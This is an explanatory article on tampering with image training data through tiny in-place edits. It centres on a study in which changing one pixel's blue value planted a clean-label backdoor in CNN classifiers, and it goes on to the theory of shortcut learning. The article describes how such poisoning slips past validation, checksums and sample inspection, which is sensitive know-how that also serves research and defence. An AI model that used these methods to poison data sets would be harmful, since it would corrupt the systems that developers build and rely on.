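# Data tampering by small in-place changes: single-pixel edits and other subtle alterations

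## What does it mean to alter data in place, and how is a small change measured?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so anyone who can edit the data can change that behaviour without touching the model's code. In data tampering by small in-place changes, the attacker leaves every record where it is, usually with its original label, and edits the content so slightly that the people who handle the data are unlikely to notice. The edit can be as small as one colour value in one pixel. In *Are You Tampering With My Data?* (2018), Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues changed one such value in every training image of a single class, and most of the networks they trained on the altered data learned to respond to the changed pixel. Text, sound recordings and program files can also be tampered with, but images dominate the research on hidden marks of this kind, according to *Adversarial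 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Images, classifiers and the three sets

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each colour pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of 60,000 small photographs that researchers have long used to test image recognition. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the simplest version of the files, in which each record starts with one byte for the label, a number from 0 to 9 that stands for a class such as airplane, frog or truck. Then come 1,024 bytes of red values, 1,024 of green and 1,024 of blue, and the next record follows immediately. Because each colour value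 takes up one byte, someone can tamper with a picture by overwriting a single byte.

A classifier is a model that takes such a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. It learns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. A training algorithm runs the examples through the model, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times.

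Developers divide their labelled data into three sets. The algorithm learns from the training set. During training, developers check its progress on the validation set and use the results to decide when to stop or which settings to change. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate the model's final accuracy. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, insist that the test set be independent of the training set, because otherwise the estimate is unreliable. That independence is hard to secure against a tamperer, because developers often split all three sets from one stored collection, and a person who edits the collection before the split has edited all three. A model that has learned to rely on the edit will then score well on the validation and test images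 because they also contain it.

### What an in-place alteration leaves unchanged

In-place alteration means changing the content of existing records without adding, removing or (usually) relabelling any. Suppose a data set is a list of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an image and its label. After the alteration there are still N pairs, in the same order and with the same labels, but some of the images xᵢ have been replaced by slightly different images x̃ᵢ. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who may modify at most n records and must keep each modified image within a distance ε of the original. They also consider an attacker who may replace up to n records with anything at all, which keeps the number of records the same but allows large changes.

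People who receive a data set tend to run a few quick checks. They count the records in total and by class, review some labels, and look at a handful of samples. These checks are much better at catching some of the four ways of tampering than others.

| Tampering | Total count | Count per class | Label review | Glance at samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding records | changes | changes | finds nothing if the new labels are correct | may turn up odd images |
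| Deleting records | changes | changes | finds nothing | finds nothing |
| Relabelling records | same | usually changes | finds wrong labels | finds wrong labels if they appear beside the images |
| Altering content slightly | same | same | finds nothing | seldom finds anything |

*Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) describes an attack designed around these checks. It makes image classifiers less accurate by blurring the differences between similar classes, under three conditions of stealth: the total number of images stays the same, so does the number in each class, and no colour value changes by more than 8/255 of the full range. Zahálka calls a changed count "a dead giveaway" because counts are so easy to obtain. Each CIFAR-10 file should be exactly 30,730,000 bytes long, and it stays that length if somebody overwrites a blue value of 200 with a 0. The edit does change the file's checksum, a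 short code computed from all its bytes, which Krizhevsky publishes for every download. A checksum helps only if someone computed it while the data were clean and the recipient checks the file against it.

A reviewer who glances at a random sample of images can miss the tampering even when the sample contains altered images. Suppose an attacker has altered one value in every airplane image in the CIFAR-10 training set. That is 5,000 images out of 50,000, a poison fraction (the share of training records altered) of 10%, but only about one in every 30,000 bytes of the training data. A reviewer who draws 100 images at random will see about ten altered ones, and the chance of drawing none is roughly 3 in 100,000. Whether the reviewer notices the change depends on the picture. Alberti and colleagues print two airplane photographs with the same pixel altered in each. The spot is visible in one,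 but in the other it is hard to find even for a reader who knows where it is.

An attacker who edits data in place can also alter every record, whereas added records can never make up the whole dataset. Adding 50,000 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones gives the attacker control of half the result, and further additions never bring that share to 100%. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) point out that this seemingly minor difference considerably affects how attacks work and how well they succeed. They still study added records because they consider editing existing ones less realistic, since it requires access to the defender's database, while anyone can put images on the web and wait for a collector to pick them up.

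Whether an attacker is adding data or altering it depends on whose collection is meant. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper from Intel, works through the case of a developer who assembles a training set from two suppliers, one of which the attacker controls. The attacker makes limited changes to the compromised supplier's files, faint enough to get past the people who inspect the images while labelling them. From the developer's side, the attacker only contributes some of the data and cannot see the rest. The attacker has therefore altered the supplier's data in place without breaking into the developer's own database.

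### Before training or after, and to what end

Poisoning alters a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Because this changes the model itself, the fault stays until someone retrains it on clean data. Evasion alters an input to a model that is already trained, so that the model answers wrongly. It leaves the model unchanged, so the attacker has to tamper with each new input.

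Evasion and poisoning are easy to confuse because each has a well-known one-pixel version. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used evasion: they took trained networks and searched each image for a single pixel whose change would produce a wrong answer. Alberti and colleagues used poisoning, choosing one pixel position in advance and altering it before training. The same edit to stored data can serve either purpose. Changing a scan in a hospital archive is poisoning if the scan goes into a training set, and evasion if a trained model is used to diagnose from it.

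Attackers also have different aims. Some want the model to get worse at everything. Security researchers call this an availability attack, as in the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), while other papers call it "indiscriminate" or "untargeted". Other attackers want to cause one chosen error and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, which is called an integrity attack. This term can mislead because in ordinary computer security, as Berghoff and colleagues explain, integrity means that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. Every in-place alteration violates integrity in that sense, whatever the attacker hopes to gain.

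The two aims carry different risks of discovery. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a general loss of accuracy usually shows up in the figures developers already monitor. Developers may still take the loss for an honest mistake. Zahálka's approach relies on this, since an attacker who settles for moderate damage leaves them looking for a fault in their own training procedure. A single chosen error barely changes the overall accuracy, so monitoring that figure is unlikely to reveal it.

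An attacker with the second aim has two options. In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses particular inputs in advance, such as one person's photograph, and causes the model to misclassify them. The attacker can instead plant a backdoor, which is a learned response to a particular mark, called the trigger, and has no effect on inputs without it. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a poisoned model that classifies ordinary stop signs and speed-limit signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. In a one-pixel backdoor, the trigger is the altered pixel.

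Indiscriminate and targeted poisoning attacks alter only the training data, while a backdoor attack also requires the attacker to add the trigger to the input later. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, uses this distinction to sort the literature.

Poisoning is clean-label when it alters only the content and leaves every label correct. Attackers often have to work this way because they don't control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone may submit a program file but antivirus tools decide its label. Clean labels also help attackers hide. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, notes that the poisoning passes inspections that would catch a wrong label, because each record still agrees with its label. The definition doesn't limit how much the content changes, so the size of the change has to be measured separately.

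### Three measures of a change

Researchers usually scale colour values to run from 0 to 1, by dividing by 255, and then compare the original image x with the altered image x′ value by value. Three measures are standard, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets them side by side:

- **L0** is the number of values that differ.
- **L2** is the overall distance, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²: square every difference, add up the squares and take the root.
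- **L-infinity** is the largest single difference, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

Some authors count L0 in pixels instead of values. A pixel whose red, green and blue values have all changed then counts as 1 instead of 3, so readers comparing two papers have to check which count each one uses.

One edit to a 32 by 32 colour image changes a single blue value from 200 to 0. A second edit to the same original image raises all 3,072 values by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, assuming none starts above 247.

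| Edit | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue value from 200 to 0 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Every value up by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The single-value edit has the same size under L2 and L-infinity, 200/255 = 0.78, because there is only one difference to square. The uniform shift has an L-infinity size of 8/255 = 0.031 and an L2 size of √3,072 times that, or about 1.74. The single-value edit is therefore smaller than the shift by a factor of 3,072 under L0, 25 times as large under L-infinity, and a little under half the size under L2. The L2 comparison depends on how many values the shift covers. If the attacker raised only 625 of the 3,072 values by 8 steps, the two edits would have the same L2 size, because 25² = 625.

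A single rule can also produce changes of different sizes in different images. "Set this blue value to 0" can lower the value by 200 steps in one photograph, by 12 in another, and not at all where the blue was already 0. L0 never exceeds 1, while L-infinity can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This partly explains why an altered pixel is obvious in some pictures and hard to see in others. Removing the blue from a white pixel leaves a yellow dot, while removing it from a dark pixel makes little visible difference.

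One pixel is 0.098% of a 32 by 32 image but only 0.002% of a 224 by 224 image, the size many standard networks expect. (Alberti and colleagues quote 0.03% for the small image because they count one value out of 3,072.) None of the three measures reflects this difference. Changing one blue value from 200 to 0 scores 1, 0.78 and 0.78 in an image of any size. But an L2 figure means little without the image's dimensions, because the L2 size of the uniform shift grows with the number of values. It rises from 1.74 in the small image to about 12.2 in the large one, although each value changes by the same amount in both.

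These numbers may be poor measures of how large a change looks to people. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) remark in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that researchers mostly pick a measure by default, and that its relation to human perception is "not straightforward". L0 treats a change of one step in 255 the same as a change from black to white, so thousands of invisible changes count as a huge edit. Sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly every value, many of them by a lot, but the photograph looks the same to a viewer.

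The choice of measure also determines which attacks a defence must handle. Defenders commonly assume that the attacker stays within a small L-infinity limit, often 8/255. This limit allows the uniform shift, which alters all 3,072 values, but excludes the edit that changes a single blue value by 25 times the limit. Sosnin and colleagues also state their bound on altered images in L-infinity, so a guarantee like theirs with ε set at 8/255 would not cover the one-pixel edit.

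## What happened when Alberti and colleagues changed one pixel in each training image?

Alberti and six colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of the one-pixel edit in a short paper. Six of the seven were at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland and one was at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. They posted the paper as a preprint in August 2018 and presented it a month later in Munich at the Workshop on Objectionable Content and Misinformation, part of the European Conference on Computer Vision. Springer published the proceedings in 2019, so the paper may be cited under either year.

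Two developments prompted the work: Stuxnet, a sophisticated computer worm that many people suspected a state had written, and the growth of a habit among machine-learning researchers of training on large data sets from the internet. An attacker as skilled and patient as Stuxnet's creators could publish a large, useful data set with a slight alteration and wait for people to train on it. Most earlier research on fooling neural networks had dealt with evasion, but Alberti and colleagues wanted to know what an attacker could achieve through the data alone, without ever seeing the network.

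### One blue value in every image of a class

Alberti and colleagues picked one pixel position at random and set its blue value to 0 in every training and validation image of a single class, which they call class A. They left the red and green values and the other nine classes unchanged, and all the labels stayed correct. In the test set, they left class A unedited and made the same pixel change to the images of a different class, B.

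| Set | Class A | Class B | Other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | marked | clean | clean |
| Validation | marked | clean | clean |
| Test | clean | marked | clean |

Suppose class A is airplanes and class B is frogs. A network that has learned to recognise airplanes by their shape will get both classes right in the test, because setting one pixel's blue value to 0 hardly alters the shapes in an image. But a network that has learned that a blue value of 0 at that position means "airplane" will label the marked frogs as airplanes and fail to recognise the clean airplanes.

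This procedure doesn't depend on the network. Other researchers had computed "universal" patterns, each of which could make a trained network misclassify many images. They needed the trained network to compute these patterns, and Alberti and colleagues point out that such a pattern is tied to that network. A randomly chosen pixel requires no such computation, and the same altered data can affect any network later trained on them.

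### Two data sets, six networks and ordinary training

The first data set was CIFAR-10, split into 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs. The second was SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which contains digits cropped from Google Street View pictures of houses. It has about 73,000 training and 26,000 test images, also 32 by 32 pixels in colour, and its ten classes are the digits 0 to 9.

All six networks were convolutional: they slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns such as edges, and combine the results over several layers. Four were well-known designs: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The numbers in the last three names are layer counts. The team designed the other two. BCNN is a basic network with only three convolutional layers. SIRRN is a version of ResNet-18 that takes images of 32 by 32 pixels instead of the usual 224 by 224, so the small photographs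 don't have to be enlarged first.

The training was as ordinary as possible. Each network went through the training set 20 times (20 epochs), and the team measured its accuracy on the validation set after each pass. The quantity that training reduces, called the cross-entropy loss, is

L = −log( e^(x_y) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ) )

where xⱼ is the network's score for class j and y is the correct label. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.1 the loss is 2.3. The formula takes no account of which part of the picture produced the score. A network can therefore reduce its loss on airplanes just as well by detecting the altered pixel as by recognising wings.

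### What counted as success

Alberti and colleagues set three conditions. "Non obtrusiveness" required the network to recognise class A in the training and validation images about as well as a network trained on the original data, so that its developers would see nothing wrong. "Trigger strength" required it to often mistake marked images of class B for class A. "Causality effectiveness" required it to often fail to recognise class A once the mark was gone.

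The causality condition lets the experimenters rule out other features of the set-up as the cause of the errors, because a network that can no longer recognise airplanes when one blue value returns to normal must have been relying on that value. They concede in a footnote that someone attacking a real system would not want this property.

Alberti and colleagues checked the last two conditions with confusion matrices. A confusion matrix is a grid with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so a perfect classifier has all its images on the diagonal. After a perfect attack of this kind, all class B images would be in column A, and no class A images would be on the diagonal.

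### How often the networks got class B wrong

The table gives the percentage of class B test images that each network misclassified. The "original" columns are for networks trained on the unaltered data, and the "altered" columns are for networks trained with the mark on class A and tested with it on class B.

| Network | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, altered | SVHN, original | SVHN, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
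| BCNN | 28.7 | 87.2 | 12.9 | 91.4 |
| AlexNet | 11.1 | 83.7 | 5.5 | 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | 5.3 | 90.1 | 3.7 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8 | 42.4 | 3.6 | 40.9 |
| SIRRN | 4.7 | 74.1 | 3.9 | 89.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6 | 60.7 | 2.6 | 68.1 |

The error rate rose in all twelve comparisons. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 misclassified about 901 of the 1,000 class B test images, up from about 53. The average error rate over the six networks rose from 12.7% to 73.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 5.4% to 81.0% on SVHN. Every network's error rate rose by more percentage points on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, and the paper does not explain why.

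DenseNet-121 was less affected than most of the networks, but Alberti and colleagues note that it still misclassified class B about 24 times as often as before. The ratio is this high mainly because the network made few mistakes before the change. On CIFAR-10, BCNN's error rate rose by almost the same amount as DenseNet-121's (58.5 points against 58.1), but its ratio is only 3.

Alberti and colleagues group BCNN, AlexNet, VGG-16 and SIRRN as "smaller models" that fail most of the time, and contrast them with the much deeper DenseNet-121. Size is a doubtful explanation. VGG-16 has far fewer layers than DenseNet-121, but the standard VGG-16 has roughly 138 million parameters and the standard DenseNet-121 only about 8 million. Depth doesn't explain the results either, because SIRRN and ResNet-18 have almost the same layers but had error rates of 74.1% and 42.4% on the altered CIFAR-10 data.

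Unlike the other networks, ResNet-18 resisted the attack on both data sets. Alberti and colleagues suspect that it suffered because the images were much smaller than the ones it expects, which would explain both its poor performance on the original CIFAR-10 data and its resistance to the attack. The comparison with SIRRN supports this explanation, since the two networks differ mainly in the image size they expect. VGG-16 fits the explanation less well, because its standard version also expects images of 224 by 224 pixels, yet it was the most affected network on both data sets. ResNet-18 also resisted the attack on SVHN, even though it was as accurate as the better networks when trained on the original SVHN data.

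ResNet-18 was protected here, but it is vulnerable to other one-pixel alterations. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) altered one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using a different position and colour for each of the ten classes. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.0% to 15.6% for ResNet-18 and from 94.1% to 11.5% for DenseNet-121. Wu, Chen and colleagues searched for the positions and colours that would change a class's images most strongly and consistently, while Alberti and colleagues chose a position at random and always removed the blue. The 2018 figures may therefore understate what a more careful attacker could do with a single pixel.

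### Why the validation accuracy looked normal

A developer watching the training would have seen nothing unusual. Alberti and colleagues plotted SIRRN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each epoch, once with the original data and once with the airplane class altered, and found no significant difference on either the training or the validation images.

The validation set could not have revealed the problem because its airplane images also had the altered pixel. CIFAR-10 has only training and test images, so developers who want a validation set have to take it from the training images, including any that were altered.

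A made-up example shows how much this hides. Suppose a network normally classifies 90% of the images in each of ten equally sized classes correctly, and that after the tampering it identifies airplanes by the mark alone.

| Images used for the check | Airplanes right | Class B right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes marked, as in the validation set | 100% | 90% | 91% |
| All images clean | 0% | 90% | 81% |
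| Airplanes clean and class B marked, as in the test set | 0% | 0% | 72% |

On the marked validation images, the tampered network appears slightly more accurate than an untampered one. On clean images, its overall accuracy drops by nine percentage points. An attentive developer would probably notice that drop, and the result for airplanes alone would be impossible to miss. The attack therefore stays hidden only if the developer has no clean images of class A or never checks the network's results on them.

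### What the error figures leave open

The percentages include every wrong answer on class B, whichever class the network chose instead. Labelling a marked frog as a cat counts as much as labelling it as an airplane. The standard measure for backdoors, the attack success rate, is stricter. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) define it as the share of marked images, drawn from all classes except the attacker's target, that the network assigns to the target class. VGG-16's 90.1% is therefore an upper limit on how often it mistook class B for class A. The difference between the two rates could be largest for networks such as BCNN, which got 28.7% of class B wrong even without tampering. The confusion matrices show which classes the networks chose by mistake on CIFAR-10, but the table doesn't break the errors down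 this way.

The experiments also cover only one class B in each data set. They therefore don't establish the abstract's broader claim that the networks misclassify "any images to which the modification is applied", although that may well be true of other classes too.

The table also doesn't separate the effect of the altered training data from the effect of the marked test images, because the two columns for each data set differ in both. Separating them would require testing a network trained on the original data with marked images of class B, and a network trained on the altered data with clean images of class B. The table contains neither result. The mark alone is unlikely to have produced such large increases in an untampered network, because its position was random and the same for every image. Su and colleagues did fool untampered networks with one pixel, but they had to search for a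 suitable pixel in each image. The failures on clean class A images are further evidence that the networks had learned to use the mark.

Alberti and colleagues give one figure for each network and data set. They don't say how the results would change with a different pixel position, and they don't report any repeated runs. A network starts training from random parameters, so two runs on the same data can end differently. In a later paper about their own research software, *Improving Reproducible Deep Learning Workflows with DeepDIVA*, Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2019) warn that results are "highly subject" to the random start. They describe an option that repeats an experiment automatically and plots the average, best and worst results. They had also used DeepDIVA for the tampering experiments, and they published the code and commands, so others can repeat the runs.

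The class has 1,000 test images, so sampling error alone gives DenseNet-121's 60.7% a margin of about 3 points either way, and variation between training runs adds to that. A 2.9-point difference is too small to rank VGG-16 above BCNN with confidence. The main finding is much more secure, because the error rate rose by at least 18.6 points in all twelve comparisons.

It is also unclear which classes the table refers to. The paper's illustration of the procedure uses airplanes as class A and frogs as class B, but its discussion of the confusion matrices refers to classes 0 and 1, which in CIFAR-10 are airplanes and automobiles. In *A single pixel to fool an algorithm*, published in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*, Schlegel describes an experiment with dogs as class A and ships as class B. According to Schlegel, five of the six networks classified more than 70% of the ships as dogs and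 recognised fewer than 1% of the clean dogs.

These numbers don't match the paper's table, in which only four networks exceed 70% on either data set, even with every kind of error included. Schlegel may have been describing a different set of runs, which would mean the attack worked on more than one pair of classes. The paper's table is the more reliable source because it is the fuller record.

### The drawback of marking the whole class

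Because every training image of class A had the mark, the networks learned to require it for that class. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption without label poisoning* that an attacker wants the mark to be sufficient for the target class, so that adding it to any image produces the target label. The attacker doesn't want it to be necessary, because then the network also rejects genuine members of the class that lack it. In the experiments of Alberti and colleagues, the mark was both sufficient and necessary.

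In practice, this would expose the attack. Real photos of airplanes don't have a blue value missing at the right position, so a network that needs the mark would fail on them as soon as it was put to use. Strictly speaking, these networks didn't learn a proper backdoor, because the tampering causes errors even when the trigger is absent.

Guo and colleagues credit the study with the first clean-label backdoor attack, but they call this failure "a major drawback". They also object that an attacker who controls only part of the training data could not realistically alter every image of a class. That objection applies to somebody who slips a few pictures into a collection that other people maintain, but not to somebody who publishes the whole data set, as Alberti and colleagues had in mind, or who has permission to overwrite the stored files.

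Alberti and colleagues thought the attack could probably be extended so that the network still recognised class A. One of their ideas was to mark only half of the class and publish a pre-trained network along with the data. If other developers built an access-control system on that network without retraining its lower layers, a person whose picture contained the pixel might always get in. They did not test this. Barni and colleagues soon used a faint pattern spread across the whole image, instead of a single pixel, and showed that marking part of a class can be enough. Their networks still classified more than 97% of clean handwritten digits correctly.

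### The limits and defences that Alberti and colleagues named

The first limitation Alberti and colleagues list is that an attentive person can still spot the pixel. Some visualisation methods might also reveal it by highlighting the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. However, someone would have to check several examples from every class, and the highlight would look normal if the attacker had placed the pixel in the middle of the object.

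The CIFAR-10 file format also suits this attack because it stores every colour value exactly. JPEG discards fine detail to save space, so converting the marked images to JPEG could erase the mark.

Alberti and colleagues also expect average pooling, which replaces each small patch of values with their mean, to remove the mark. It probably weakens the mark without erasing it. If three values in a patch of four are 200 and the attacker has set the fourth to 0, the mean falls from 200 to 150. DenseNet-121 uses average pooling between its blocks of layers, and its error rate on class B still rose to 60.7%.

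The most important practical limitation is probably the attack's performance on larger images, since few real applications use pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The team tried the attack on part of ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, and concluded from "very raw and preliminary" experiments that the same effect would take more than one pixel, but they don't say how many. Covering the same share of a 224 by 224 image would take 49 pixels, which would be easier to see if they formed one block, but the paper doesn't show that the effect depends on the share of the image changed.

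As a defence, Alberti and colleagues suggest looking through images from every class, though they admit that this guarantees nothing and is impractical for big data sets. They consider median filtering more promising, because it replaces each value with the median of its surroundings and so removes isolated dark pixels. Smoothing the images might also help. Finally, they suggest data augmentation, which means randomly flipping, shifting or cropping the training images. Flipping an image from left to right moves the mark to the opposite side, so it no longer appears in the same place every time. They report no tests of any of these defences, and their suggestion about augmentation looks optimistic because Wu and colleagues later found that their own one-pixel alteration survived strong augmentation.

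Alberti and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and their paper a proof of concept. They ask how anyone can be certain that no such attack is already under way on popular data sets, but they offer no evidence that one is.

The group added a safeguard to its own software, DeepDIVA. The first time someone runs an experiment, the program records the name of every data file and a checksum of its contents. Before later runs, it normally does only a quick check of when the files were last modified. Alberti and colleagues note that a skilled attacker could alter the data subtly and falsify the modification time too, and they cite their own tampering study as the example. Worried users can have the program compare all the checksums instead. By then the team was describing malicious manipulation as a "very remote" threat, although in 2018 it had called such attacks plausible with current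 technology. The checksums would not help against the danger that the 2018 paper describes, because a user who downloads an already altered data set computes them from the altered files.

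## Why does a network learn the pixel instead of the object?

In the altered training set, the pixel predicts class A almost perfectly. Suppose someone sets the blue value at one position to 0 in all 5,000 airplane images of the CIFAR-10 training set. If one in 1,000 of the other 45,000 images already has a 0 there, 5,045 images have that value, and 99.1% of them are airplanes. None of the remaining images are airplanes. This correlation explains the errors on both marked images of class B and clean images of class A in the experiment by Alberti and colleagues.

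However, the object's shape also predicts the label. Only 45 of the 50,000 training images have the mark without showing an airplane, so a network could go by shape whenever the two conflict without doing worse in training. The probabilities alone don't explain why it goes by the pixel, so part of the explanation has to be how networks learn.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object. When a network relies on one, this is called shortcut learning. Shortcuts also occur naturally. Wu and colleagues give the example of cows, which mostly appear on grassland, so a network can do well enough by labelling large green areas as cows.

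### A worked example with two features

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that adjusts its parameters, called weights, the same way a neural network does. Let the label y be +1 for an airplane and −1 for anything else, with equal numbers of each. The first feature, x₁, is +1 if the mark is present and −1 if it is absent. The mark appears in every airplane image and no others, so x₁ always equals y. The second feature, x₂, is an object cue such as a wing-like shape, which equals y in 80% of the images and −y in the other 20%. The model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it to a probability of "airplane", 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Its loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−ys)).

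At each step, the training algorithm changes the weight wⱼ by the average of

(1 − p) · y · xⱼ

over all training images, where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the correct label. (A learning rate normally multiplies this average; here it is 1.) Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5 for every image. The mark always agrees with the label, so its weight rises by 0.5. The object cue agrees in 80% of the images and disagrees in 20%, so its weight rises by only 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. The last column of the table comes from a second run in which the model has only the object cue.

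| Steps | Weight of mark | Weight of object cue | Average loss | Weight of object cue, no mark in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 1.4 |

The weight on the object cue barely grows after the tenth step. By then the mark has removed most of the error from the images in which the cue is right, so those images raise the weight by only about 0.05 per step, while the images in which the cue is wrong lower it by about 0.04. The weight settles at half of what it would have reached without the mark.

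After 1,000 steps, the model gives the wing-like shape some weight, but far too little to offset the pixel. A marked image without the shape scores 6.7 − 0.7 = 6.0, which is a 99.8% probability of being an airplane. An unmarked airplane with the shape scores −6.0, which is a probability of 0.2%.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The gradient is the set of adjustments that training makes to the weights, and a feature "starves" when learning another feature has already removed the error that would have produced adjustments for it. They proved a version of this effect for a small network and two features that both occur only in one class. If every image of the class has the first feature and a tenth of them have the second, a network that is 99.99% confident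 about the class may be no more than 72% confident about an image that has only the second.

In another experiment, researchers brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph, then trained a standard network to tell the two animals apart. It scored 100% on test pictures with the same change and 43.2% on untouched ones, which is worse than random guessing. The training pictures still showed whiskers and ears, but brightness alone was enough to tell the animals apart.

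*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect exactly: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy loss in a simplified, nearly linear network with two features of unequal strength. It borrows an example from earlier work, a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A learner can predict every move from the arrows and finish the book without learning chess. The proof concerns the end of training and, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, doesn't explicitly show the gradients shrinking along the way.

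The object cue in the worked example is also weaker than a real one, because the content of a real photograph, such as one of an airplane, completely determines its label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this harder case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They gave a linear model one object feature that was always right, one shortcut that was right for 90% of the training examples but ten times as large, and 298 features of pure noise. The model got all 1,000 training examples right. It scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, although the object feature alone would have given it 100%. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the rest.

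Puli and colleagues attribute this to the margin, the model's score in favour of the correct label. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margins grow, and in a linear model this leads to the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A feature that is ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin, so the model can use smaller weights if it relies on a shortcut feature with large values.

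*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues that the margin is only part of the cause. In their analysis, a network learns along many directions, each with its own strength λ. After time t, the error along a direction is e^(−ηλt) of its original size, where η is the learning rate. When ηt is 5, a direction with λ = 1 has 0.7% of its error left, while one with λ = 0.1 still has 61%. Features shared by most of the training data have larger λ. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues proved that these features also keep more influence after training, even when the loss penalises large scores.

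They also put a patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits and varied its size from 7 × 7 pixels down to one. By their measure, smaller patches were harder for the network to pick up. A single pixel is therefore a weak signal, and it probably has to be consistent for the network to learn it.

Both theories have led to training methods that penalise large or uneven margins. These methods work well on some natural shortcuts. The penalty in *Gradient Starvation*, for example, raised accuracy on digits with misleading colours from 23.7% to 68.4%, although the researchers used the test conditions to tune it. In the worked example, however, the mark is always right and the object cue is sometimes wrong, so the only way to give every image the same margin is to put all the weight on the mark. The penalty would eventually remove what little the model had learned about wings.

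Truong and Truong (2026) show how much a few exceptions matter in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. They put a coloured border around CIFAR-10 images, with one colour for each class, and varied how often the colour matched the class. They then trained a small network on these images and tested it on images without borders.

| Training images with the right border colour | Accuracy without borders |
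|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

Nearly 50 points of accuracy depend on the last 5% of the images. A network that relies only on the border keeps misclassifying these images, and the remaining error makes it learn about objects. Alberti and colleagues marked every image in class A, so that class had no such exceptions.

### Shortcuts that researchers made on purpose

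Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, built a shortcut directly out of the loss. They wanted to let people publish photographs that nobody could usefully train on. Noise designed to fool a trained network raises its loss on an image. Huang and colleagues did the opposite and looked for error-minimising noise, which lowers the loss on the correct label so far that the network has almost nothing left to learn from the image. In symbols, they solved

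min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with no value of δ larger than 8/255,

where θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the noise and L for the loss. They alternated between the two minimisations. On CIFAR-10 they trained a network for ten steps on the noisy images, adjusted the noise to reduce the loss further, and repeated this until the network made very few errors.

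The noise can be one pattern for a whole class or a separate pattern for each image. A ResNet-18 scored about 95% when trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, but 16.42% when trained with class patterns and 19.93% with separate ones. Even random noise prevented the network from learning if all images of a class had the same pattern, but only after about 15 epochs, so a developer who stopped training before then could avoid the damage.

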